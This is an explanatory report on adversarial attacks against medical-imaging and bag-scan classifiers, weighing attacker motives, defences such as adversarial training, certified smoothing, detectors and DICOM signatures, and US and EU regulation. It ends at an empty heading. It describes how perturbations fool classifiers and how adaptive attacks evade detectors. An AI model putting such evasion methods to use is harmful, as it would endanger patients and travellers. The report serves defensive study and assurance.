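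A needless bag search takes a few minutes, but checkpoints screen a very large number of bags. If software wrongly flagged 1% of carry-on bags and each search took three minutes, US checkpoints would do 21 million extra searches a year, which would take about a million hours of staff time. On the record day alone, there would be about 73,000 extra searches. The software would raise more than 3,000 false alarms for every gun that officers found. The 1% and the three minutes are made-up figures, but any plausible ones would give far more false alarms than guns found.

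Closing a checkpoint or clearing a terminal costs much more. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the checkpoint closes while police respond to a gun, and a convincing false alarm could presumably have the same effect until someone opened the bag. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 provides a very rough estimate of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) cites an estimate that the shutdown cost the US economy $7.25 billion and reports that it disrupted six million passengers, which works out to about $1,200 per passenger. At that rate, an evacuation that delayed 5,000 people would cost about $6 million. The true cost is probably lower, because the shutdown cancelled more than 9,000 flights and most evacuations only delay them.

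### Missed cancers and needless biopsies

A missed cancer does harm by delaying treatment. The tumour may grow or spread before the next scan or the first symptoms, and treatment may then be harsher or come too late. The harm varies widely, because some tumours hardly change in a year and others become incurable in that time.

A false report of cancer leads to more scans, days or weeks of fear and often a biopsy. The biopsy usually reveals the error, but some patients are treated without one.

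The number of errors of each kind that an attack would cause depends mainly on whom the attacker targets. Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 have cancer. The software detects 90% of cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy women (its specificity). Without an attack, it finds 54 cancers, misses 6 and raises 994 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 is a cancer.

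Now suppose someone alters 1% of the images, chosen at random, to show the opposite of the truth. Assume the tampering works as often as it did for Zhou and colleagues, 95.5% of the time when hiding a cancer and 65.5% when adding one. Of the 100 altered images, on average 0.6 come from women with cancer. The software would have caught 0.54 of these, and the tampering hides 0.52. The other 99.4 come from healthy women. The software would have cleared 89.5 of these, and the tampering turns 59 into false alarms.

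| Images altered | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 994 |
| 100 at random | 6.5 | 1,053 |
| 1, from a woman known to have cancer | 6.9 | 994 |
| 60, from all the women with cancer | 57.5 | 994 |

Random tampering thus causes about 114 false alarms for each cancer it hides. The missed cancers do more total harm only if each is more than about 114 times as bad as a false alarm, and it is not obvious whether that is true. An attacker who picks women with cancer causes no false alarms, and tampering with a single well-chosen image hides 0.86 cancers on average, more than tampering with a hundred random ones.

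In screening, it is difficult for an attacker to pick a woman who has cancer, because the scan is meant to find out who does. The attacker would need an earlier test result or would have to read the scans before the hospital did. If the attacker picked at random from the women the software flags, only about 1 pick in 19 would have cancer.

The 60 cancers and the two 90% figures are round numbers, not measurements from a screening programme. Zhou and colleagues' classifier missed many more cancers than the calculation assumes, and a better one might be harder or easier to fool. The calculation also assumes one image per woman, but the women in that study had more than three on average, so hiding a tumour could mean altering several views consistently. The result is a count of the software's errors, not of patients harmed. A radiologist might still catch some of those errors, though this kind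 of tampering is meant to deceive radiologists too.

### The case for fraud

Mirsky and colleagues listed insurance fraud, terrorism and murder among the possible reasons for altering a scan. Finlayson and colleagues concentrated on money in their 2019 *Science* article. They put medical fraud at $250 billion, a figure that includes fraud that doesn't involve images. One common form is upcoding, in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service than the one it provided. Insurers use software to catch this, and clinics shape their claims to get past it.

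Finlayson and colleagues expected the contest to escalate. If an insurer paid for mole surgery only after a software check, a dishonest clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer would respond by checking that each image belongs to the right patient. This is feasible because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, as Finlayson and colleagues had noted in 2018. The clinic could then add a faint perturbation to the patient's own image, which would pass the checks because it keeps the patient's identifying features.

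Fraud of this kind can injure patients. The 2018 paper cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Finlayson told Metz and Smith (2019) that scans altered to satisfy an insurer's software could also stay in a patient's permanent record and affect later decisions.

Drug trials offer larger rewards. If a regulator let software measure whether tumours had shrunk, a company could perturb the scans taken after treatment to make its drug look effective. The 2018 paper cites a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. In another of the paper's examples, official rules oblige an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could save money by perturbing the images of mildly affected patients so that the software missed the disease.

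Finlayson made the comparison with murder outside the *Science* article, telling Axios that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he wrote that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few seemed motivated to do it.

This is a good argument against murder as a common motive, but it also counts against fraud. Matthew Lungren, a Stanford specialist in medical imaging, told Axios that there were "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". Finlayson answers in the FAQ that many doctors who would never submit another patient's scan might rotate an image or send the most favourable of several. That seems right, but rotating or selecting images is much milder than calculated perturbation and needs little or no technical skill.

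The larger gap in the fraud argument was that the incentive did not yet exist. Finlayson wrote in 2019 that he could find no insurer or regulator using image-recognition software for approvals, and that attacks on imaging were therefore not very realistic at the time. Later work such as *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, on software that detects COVID-19 in CT scans, also names insurance fraud as a risk. This is a plausible motive, but not evidence that such fraud has happened.

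### Slee's reply

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Tom Slee objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as the likely attackers when many of them are correcting a bad system. He defines a workaround as an input crafted to correct a model's mistake, whereas an adversarial input is crafted to cause one. A researcher in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the right answer, but an outsider can't do so in a clinic, where nobody may know whether a borderline mole is malignant.

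When software took over benefit decisions in Ontario welfare offices, Slee writes, caseworkers learned to enter data in ways that produced results closer to their own reading of the client's needs and the law. Doctors have similar reasons to adjust what they submit. Slee quotes a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse treatments they should cover and then approve them on appeal, knowing that many patients and doctors won't have time to appeal. He argues that security measures aimed only at doctors would favor insurers and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry workers.

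The *Science* article is less one-sided than this suggests. Finlayson and colleagues describe how the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised against billing for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. The society recommended billing instead for the component diseases the patients really had, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who words a record so that an insurer's risk software won't block a painkiller for a patient who badly needs it. But Slee is right that they say little in the article about misconduct by insurers. The example of an insurer who perturbs eye images appears only in the 2018 paper.

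Slee's argument is strongest for billing codes and written notes, where several descriptions of the same patient can all be true, and weaker for altered images. A doctor who alters a photograph to get a real melanoma treated may be right about the patient, but leaves a false image in the record that the next doctor or program may rely on. Recording a disagreement with the software would be safer, provided the insurer offers a quick way to do so. If it doesn't, punishing the doctor won't help patients who are wrongly denied treatment.

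Workarounds and fraud may also be easier to tell apart across many cases than in one. Laboratories normally examine moles after surgeons remove them. If most of the moles that the software approved as melanomas at a clinic turn out to be harmless, the clinic is probably not correcting the software's mistakes. This test doesn't work for treatments that leave no tissue to examine, and an insurer that refuses surgery never learns what a laboratory would have found.

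### What each attacker would need

The published discussion of motives concerns mostly clinics, insurers and drug companies. The rest of this comparison is inference from what the attacks require.

| Attacker | Aim | What an image attack would need | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | A missed weapon | A similar detector to practise on, and luck with how the bag lies in the scanner | Ordinary concealment |
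| Fraudulent clinic | Payment for needless treatment | An insurer that relies on image software, and a perturbation that works on it | Upcoding, or sending the most favourable photograph |
| Insurer | Fewer claims to pay | Access to images before someone else's software reads them | Refusing claims |
| Extortionist | A ransom | Access to a hospital's scans, and proof of having changed some | Locking or stealing data |
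| State | Harm to one person, or wide disruption | Access to the right scan, and secrecy | Conventional spying and sabotage |

A failed attack is worse for a smuggler than for a clinic. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. A clinic that tries it on 100 claims is paid for 30 of them and learns something about the software from each of the 70 refusals. A smuggler gets one attempt, with a 70% chance of an alarm and perhaps an arrest, and can't practise on the real machine. Ordinary concealment can fail too. McGreal (2026), in *Sharp weapon discovered by TSA tucked inside unusual item*, reports that an X-ray at Love Field airport in Dallas revealed a pocketknife inside a toothpaste tube. But ordinary concealment costs almost nothing to try, and it may deceive the screener as well as the software.

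An insurer that runs its own software doesn't need to fool it, because the insurer can raise the threshold for a positive result. Perturbing images would make sense only if the rules required an independent system, as in the eye-surgery scenario. Even then, the insurer would be falsifying medical records over a coverage dispute, a large legal risk for a company that can already refuse claims.

Tampering with scans has one advantage over locking files for an extortionist, which is that backups don't immediately solve the problem. A hospital that learns someone has altered a few scans, but not which ones, has reason to doubt all of them. It may have to compare thousands with clean copies or repeat them. The attacker only needs to show that the threat is real, and doesn't have to fool a classifier or cause a wrong diagnosis. However, ransomware is still simpler, and criminals already know that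 it makes money.

Of the possible attackers, a state could most easily steal a model, break into a hospital and wait for a particular patient. But hiding that patient's cancer would be an unreliable way to kill them, since the tumour might grow slowly or another doctor might find it. A false diagnosis would work faster if the aim were to harm a politician, a motive that Mirsky and colleagues also named. Further tests would probably correct the diagnosis within weeks, but a scan leaked in the last days of an election campaign could do damage before then.

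## Defences that have been tested

Some defences make the model harder to fool, or screen out images altered to fool it. Others protect the image file, so that a hospital can tell whether anyone has changed a scan since the scanner made it.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's settings, θ, to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

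min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, J is the loss and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. E is the average over the training images. The computer can't find the exact worst perturbation, so it approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats the process using the updated network. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a common problem in which the training loss keeps falling while the loss on test images starts to rise, so developers have to stop training early.

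Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tried adversarial training on software that sorts microscope slides of kidney cancer into three types. They compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that passes small filters across the image), with a vision transformer. They trained both on slides from 897 patients in a public collection and tested them on slides from 249 patients at a German hospital. The strongest of three attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.0015, less than half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the AUC.

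| Network | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The convolutional network's AUC on stomach cancer, a harder task, fell from 0.782 to 0.000 under the strong attack. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.595 but lowered the AUC on unaltered slides to 0.754.

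The protection was also specific to the kind of attack used in training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from the image instead of adding a pattern. At its strongest setting, it changed 56% of the convolutional network's answers without adversarial training and 76% with it. For the transformer, the figures were 45% and 64%. Liu and colleagues similarly found that training on faint perturbations of bag scans gave almost no protection against an added object.

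### How much safer transformers are

In the kidney test, the transformer that had not been trained against attacks did far better than the ordinary convolutional network, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for pathology because of their "inherent protection". But this advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the limit on attack size to 0.1, where projected gradient descent changed 64% of the convolutional network's answers and 61% of the transformer's. They considered such attacks less relevant because a person might notice them, but they based their estimate of what a person notices on one doctor looking at three image tiles.

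In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one fixed pattern that changes each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, and added it to images of nine tissue types. They optimised it on a transformer called UNI2-h, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 12%. Without further adaptation, the same pattern also lowered the accuracy of two other transformers, Virchow2 from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

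The pattern was about 50 times as strong as the strongest attack in the kidney table, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Transformers resist tiny changes better, but lose most of that advantage against larger changes that Wang and colleagues still describe as almost indistinguishable by eye.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks learn useful patterns that people can't see. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated Ilyas et al.'s relabelling experiment on medical images. A network that could learn only from such patterns classified 59% of tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

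Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these patterns, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points in all five datasets that Mouton and colleagues tested. The table shows the two datasets with the largest reported losses. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Test images | Tissue, ordinary training | Tissue, adversarial training | Retina, ordinary training | Retina, adversarial training |
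|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Attacked, up to 4 grey levels | About 0% | 57.5% | About 0% | 59.0% |

The adversarially trained networks did better on accidentally degraded images in four of the five datasets, which may matter more to a hospital than resistance to attack. But the ordinary networks had not been trained on degraded images, and training them on such images might close part of the gap. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

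The loss of accuracy can do more harm than the attacks would. In the earlier screening example, 60 of 10,000 women had cancer and the software found 54 of them. If adversarial training lowered its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it would find 48, and six more women would go undiagnosed whether or not anyone attacked. The defence would have to stop attacks from hiding more than six cancers, or more than one in ten, to reduce the total number missed. The clinic could lower the threshold to find those six cancers again, but would then get more false alarms.

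The ten-point loss is an assumption, and some networks lose much less. The kidney classifier lost only 0.006 of AUC, probably in part because it was trained to resist changes about a tenth as large as those in the table above. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss for a model that judges CT image quality. A developer has to measure the loss for each product, in terms of disease missed at the threshold in use.

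### A guarantee for small changes

Surviving attacks doesn't prove that a defence works. Certified defences offer a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. The most widely applicable is randomised smoothing, which adds different random noise to each of thousands of copies of an image, runs the classifier on them, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn an answer given for a large majority of them.

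Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the guarantee as

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The radius r limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

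Suppose σ is 0.25 and a classifier labels at least 99% of the noisy copies of the earlier 50,000-pixel mole photograph as benign. The radius r is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker who spread a change of this size evenly could alter each pixel by 0.0026, about two thirds of a grey level. The attack in the earlier example altered each pixel by 0.02, for a total change of 4.5, nearly eight times the radius. More noise would enlarge the radius but would also hide details the classifier needs.

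The vote is also slow. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that it requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that sampling leaves a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues cut the computation per image nearly tenfold on everyday photographs. They also avoid the usual extra training on noisy images, which can lower ordinary accuracy.

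A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A program that called every mole benign would receive a certificate for every photograph. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image can also receive one after an attack, in which case the certificate shows that the wrong answer is stable. A limit on pixel changes also doesn't normally cover rotation, the cruder method in the *Science* figure.

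Medical versions are at an early stage. *SafeMed-R1* applies the vote to a medical vision-language model, but adds noise only to the image, so the guarantee doesn't extend to text planted in the question. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) address confidence scores in *CalCErt*, because an attack can leave a diagnosis unchanged but make its confidence score far too high. They grouped cases by confidence and calculated a limit on how far each group's average confidence could stray from its true accuracy under attack.

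On eight medical datasets, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups with transformer networks. On three other datasets, whose test images differed from those used to set the limit, it held for as few as 23% with a convolutional network. Even on the first eight, the limit was typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual error, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it ruled out little. The method also estimates an attack's effect from the gradient at the original image, so it is not a strict proof.

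### Detecting attacked images

A separate program can try to recognise attacked images before they reach the classifier. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five such detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were deep networks, and three were simpler statistical methods that used a network's internal values. The attack was projected gradient descent, limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey level. The test sets contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

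| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The detectors often missed smaller perturbations, but these also did less harm to the classifier.

Joel and colleagues then compared detection with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. With no defence, the cancer classifiers were right about half the time. After the ResNet detector removed suspicious images, accuracy was 76% on CT, 76% on mammograms and 74% on MRI. Adversarial training gave 76%, 67% and 88%. Using both gave 78%, 70% and 80%, which beat the better single defence only on CT. The detection figures leave out the attacked images that the detector caught, and those patients still need a diagnosis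 from a clean copy, a new scan or a radiologist.

Like radiologists who look for fakes, detectors raise false alarms on genuine images. Wang and colleagues built one that detected 99.78% of attacked tissue images and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. Software usually cuts a pathology slide into many small images, so a clean slide cut into 1,000 pieces would produce about five false alarms. A laboratory would need a rule for the whole slide, such as a minimum number of flagged pieces.

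### Why detectors fail against attackers who know about them

The attackers in the 2023 comparison knew the classifier but took no account of the detector. An adaptive attack includes both. If D is the detector's score for "attacked", the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

J(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

The first term rewards a wrong diagnosis, the second penalises detection, and λ sets the balance between them. A neural-network detector has gradients, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent on the whole expression.

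Wang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a simpler defence, a filter that blurs each image slightly to remove the pattern. The filter largely restored accuracy against their original attack. They then included the filter in the optimisation to search for a pattern that would survive blurring, and accuracy fell substantially in all seven models they tested. Even without an attack, the filter blurred the cell structures that a pathologist needs to see.

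"Robustness tokens" are extra inputs that a developer trains to steady a transformer's output. In tests, they barely affected accuracy on clean images and raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%. Prov-GigaPath's accuracy under attack fell from 49% to 10%. A defence can therefore leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged and still make a model easier to fool.

Cullen and colleagues describe the field's history as a cycle in which each defence counters known attacks and someone then finds a new attack. Tests are most informative when researchers try to break their own defence, which most medical studies of detectors have not done.

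### Signing the image

A hospital can avoid part of this contest by checking whether the file has changed at all. A digital signature makes this possible in five steps:

1. The scanner runs the finished image through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string of bits. With SHA-256, the string has 256 bits, and changing one pixel gives a completely different string.
2. The scanner encrypts this hash with a private key that no other machine has. The result is the signature.
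3. The scanner stores the signature in the image file, together with a certificate that identifies the key's owner and contains a matching public key.
4. The PACS, the radiologist's workstation or the diagnostic software later calculates the hash again from the file it received, and uses the public key to recover the original hash.
5. If the two hashes match and the hospital recognises the certificate, nobody has changed the signed data since the scanner signed it.

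The diagnostic software has to make this check before it resizes or converts the image, since either step changes the hash.

DICOM has provided for digital signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) describe the scanner's signature as a "lifetime data integrity check" but leave it optional, even for equipment that supports it. DICOM also lets a technician or physician sign after identifying themselves with a login or smart card.

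The scanner's signature must cover at least the pixels and the identifiers of the examination. This minimum does not include the patient's name, so a hospital has to add it to stop someone from moving a genuine scan to another patient's record.

Parts of DICOM's digital signature scheme are old. The standard's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) still permit MD5, a hash function whose inventors advise against it. In *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft from March 2026, Zhang, Ge and colleagues propose newer algorithms and a newer certificate format, because most certificate issuers no longer support the one in the standard. They also warn that some systems divide compressed image data differently when they pass it on, which can invalidate a signature even though the picture is the same.

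### How often hospitals use signatures

There seems to be no published figure for the share of hospitals that sign their scans, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most scanners do not support signatures. An earlier paper, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, blamed the lack of a shared system for issuing and checking certificates. In March 2026, RSNA still listed signing scans at capture among the measures researchers recommend.

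A hospital can add signatures to older equipment by placing a small computer between the scanner and the archive. The computer has to sit right next to the scanner, because Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans on the link between the two, and a device further along would have signed the altered images.

Signing also offers no protection unless signatures are checked. An attacker can delete the signature from a scan, and an archive that accepts unsigned images will store the altered version. The archive therefore has to reject unsigned images from any scanner that normally signs. In Radiology Today's *Hackers Can Fool Radiologists and AI Software by Manipulating Lung Cancer Scan*, the CT-GAN researchers advise administrators to make sure that receiving devices verify signatures correctly. Signatures also expire, usually within a few years, so a hospital that keeps scans for decades needs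 trusted timestamps or some other way to show when each signature was made.

### What watermarks add

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. A fragile watermark breaks when anyone edits the image, which reveals tampering much as a signature does. A robust watermark survives compression and shows where the image came from. Eichelberg and colleagues say the main advantage of watermarks is that they are harder for an attacker to remove than signatures.

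A watermark slightly degrades the image, so most proposals hide it in the background, away from the region a doctor needs to see. But a tumour added to the lung would leave a background watermark intact, unless the watermark carried a hash of the lung region. Software trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked images might also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. There is no standard for medical watermarks, and the CT-GAN researchers told Radiology Today that the vast majority of medical devices don't use them.

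### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can reveal only changes made to an image after it was signed. If an intruder controls the scanner, the scanner will sign the intruder's image. A camera will also sign a misleading image if someone alters the view before it reaches the sensor, as Oda and Takemoto did with a sticker on a phone's lens, because the image accurately records that altered view.

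A dishonest clinic is a harder problem because it may control the signing key. In Finlayson and colleagues' insurance scenario, the clinic could perturb a photograph of a mole, sign it and send it to the insurer, and the insurer's check would succeed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that signed statements about an image's origin may be inaccurate, even though altering them afterwards breaks the signature. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the integrity check in C2PA, a standard for signing ordinary photographs and videos, leaves out part of the file, and C2PA's designers did not intend it to establish authenticity.

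Camera makers could narrow this gap by moving the signature closer to the sensor. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a signing chip directly after the component that digitises the sensor's signal, with a separate key in each chip. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a camera that also records whether the image reached the signing step through a protected route. A clinic with such a camera could no longer perturb the file before signing it. It could still photograph an altered image displayed on a monitor, though a faint perturbation might not survive being photographed.

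Pathologists have another check because they still have the glass slide after the scan. Wang and colleagues suggest scanning the slide again when a detector raises an alarm. If the new image is clean, someone probably changed the old file. If the alarm returns, the laboratory can scan a slide it knows to be clean to find out whether the scanner or the patient's slide is at fault. A radiology department can't repeat a CT scan as freely, because each one exposes the patient to more radiation.

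### Which defence suits which alteration

The table shows which of the four kinds of alteration each defence addresses. Making a model more robust does not protect against content tampering. A digital signature protects the image and any signed metadata from planted text, but not the user's question or an unsigned field, and it does not help against an object placed in a suitcase.

| Defence | Faint perturbation | Changed scene | Content tampering | Planted text |
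|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps against attacks like those in training | Helps if training included similar objects | No help | Uncertain, even with misleading text in training |
| Randomised smoothing | Guarantees a stable answer for very small changes | Change usually too large | No help | Lettering usually too large a change |
| Detector | Works on familiar attacks, weak against adaptive ones | Poor on new kinds of object in bag-scan tests | Needs a detector built for edited images | Finds visible lettering, including legitimate notes |
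| Signature at capture | Reveals changes made after signing | No help | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals text added to signed data |
| Fragile watermark | Reveals changes to the areas it protects | No help | Reveals changes to the areas it protects | Reveals text added to those areas |

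## What clinical assurance asks for and what it would need

No rule in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require makers of diagnostic software to test it against adversarial inputs, though they must manage security risks in general. The official texts that mention adversarial inputs are a US draft and an EU law that does not yet apply to medical devices.

### What US law and guidance require

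The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added it in 2022, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Software that reads mammograms over a hospital network would normally qualify. Anyone who wants to sell such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security flaws that emerge after sale and a list of the software's components. They must also maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". The section does not mention adversarial inputs.

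FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued on 3 February, describes the evidence the agency recommends, but manufacturers may use other methods. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) classes it as a minor or technical update. FDA recommends fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed or unexpected input, and penetration testing, in which they try to break in. It also recommends that test reports state how independent the testers were from the developers. The list of tests includes "abuse or misuse cases" and "robustness", which a reviewer could take to cover adversarial inputs, but the list does not name any attack on a model.

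A product could pass both kinds of test and still misread every perturbed image. A perturbed mammogram is a valid file, so it won't crash the software, and random changes to pixels hardly change a classifier's score. A penetration tester who reaches the image archive has shown that an attacker could alter a scan, but hasn't shown how the software would read the altered scan.

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) comes closest to the subject. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, among the security risks. Manufacturers would have to explain how their security tests suit the risks to the model, but the only tests the draft names as a minimum are again fuzz testing and penetration testing.

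FDA suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. It also wants manufacturers to explain how they dealt with any loss of accuracy. An input check would stop a damaged file, but a faintly perturbed mammogram would pass because it fits the expected pattern. Cryptographic hashes would reveal the change, but FDA lists them under data poisoning, not evasion. Under the draft, a manufacturer would therefore have to give FDA a risk assessment and a justification of its tests, but not the results of an attack on the model.

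The FDA marks the draft as not for implementation. On 1 October 2026, the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An earlier FDA list had placed it in the second tier. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues recommended that regulators assess resistance to adversarial attacks when they review such devices.

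These documents also leave out much of the software used in health care. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that FDA regulates only some health care AI as medical devices. Software that insurers use to approve payments, the target in the earlier fraud scenarios, may face none of these requirements.

### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Security measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not prescribe a test to show that these measures work, or set a passing score, but it does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity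 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis to help with writing the standards.

According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk systems include most AI medical devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. These devices do not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the deadline for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. One of the main reasons was the delay in preparing technical standards. Products already on the market by 2 August 2028 must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the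 law firm Cooley, a company can keep selling new units of an existing model as long as the design stays materially the same.

Article 15 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device rules to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the revision would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific requirements later. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In response, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies and so has an interest in more testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients.

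For now, manufacturers have to meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. They must manage information security risks when they develop software and specify the security measures it needs, including protection against unauthorised access. Like section 524B, the regulation does not mention adversarial inputs.

### What professional bodies recommend

Radiology departments also follow guidance from their own profession. In August 2025, a team led by Po-Hao Chen published a cybersecurity paper endorsed by SIIM, the imaging informatics society whose security committee he chairs, and by the American College of Radiology (ACR). AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that the paper replaces guidelines from 2019 and covers access control, encryption, backups, software updates and response teams. These measures would keep many attackers away from the images.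 The article doesn't mention any test of how diagnostic software behaves if an attacker gets through.

ACR approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in May 2026, in collaboration with SIIM. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* lists recommendations on governance, choosing a product, acceptance testing, monitoring, drift, privacy and security. Acceptance testing, in which a hospital checks a product before using it on patients, would be a natural place to try altered images, but nothing in DI Europe's account suggests that the recommendations include this.

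### A claim about mammogram triage

An assurance case states a claim and sets out the evidence for it. The FDA refers manufacturers to an international technical report on using assurance cases for medical device security, but does not ask them for an assurance case. The following example, including its limits and detection rates, is invented to show what evidence about adversarial inputs would have to look like.

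A hospital screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 60 have cancer. Software scores each mammogram. Two radiologists read each one that scores above a threshold, and one reads each of the rest. All of them see the score. As in the earlier screening example, the software flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women, or 1,048 mammograms. The radiologists do 11,048 readings a year, compared with 20,000 if two of them read every mammogram.

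The intended use determines how much harm an attack can do. If the software only changed the order in which radiologists read the mammograms, an attacker who hid a cancer from it would delay the diagnosis, probably by hours or days. If nobody read the unflagged mammograms, the cancer could go unseen until the next screening or the first symptoms. At this hospital one radiologist reads them, so the potential harm falls between these two cases.

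The assurance case covers two attackers, an outsider who has broken into the hospital's network and an employee with access to the archive. Both can alter images anywhere between the scanner and the software, and may have a copy of the model. The case excludes anyone who controls the scanner or the software maker's computers, because that person could sign false images or replace the software. The hospital and the software maker need separate security evidence for those systems.

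Suppose that two radiologists miss 5% of the cancers that the software flags. The claim is that if one of these attackers targets a woman whose cancer the software would have flagged, screening has at most a 10% chance of missing the cancer. Under the claim, the protective measures also interrupt the normal reading of at most 1% of unaltered mammograms. Without this limit, a hospital could satisfy the claim by treating every mammogram as suspicious.

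### Why accuracy on ordinary images is not enough

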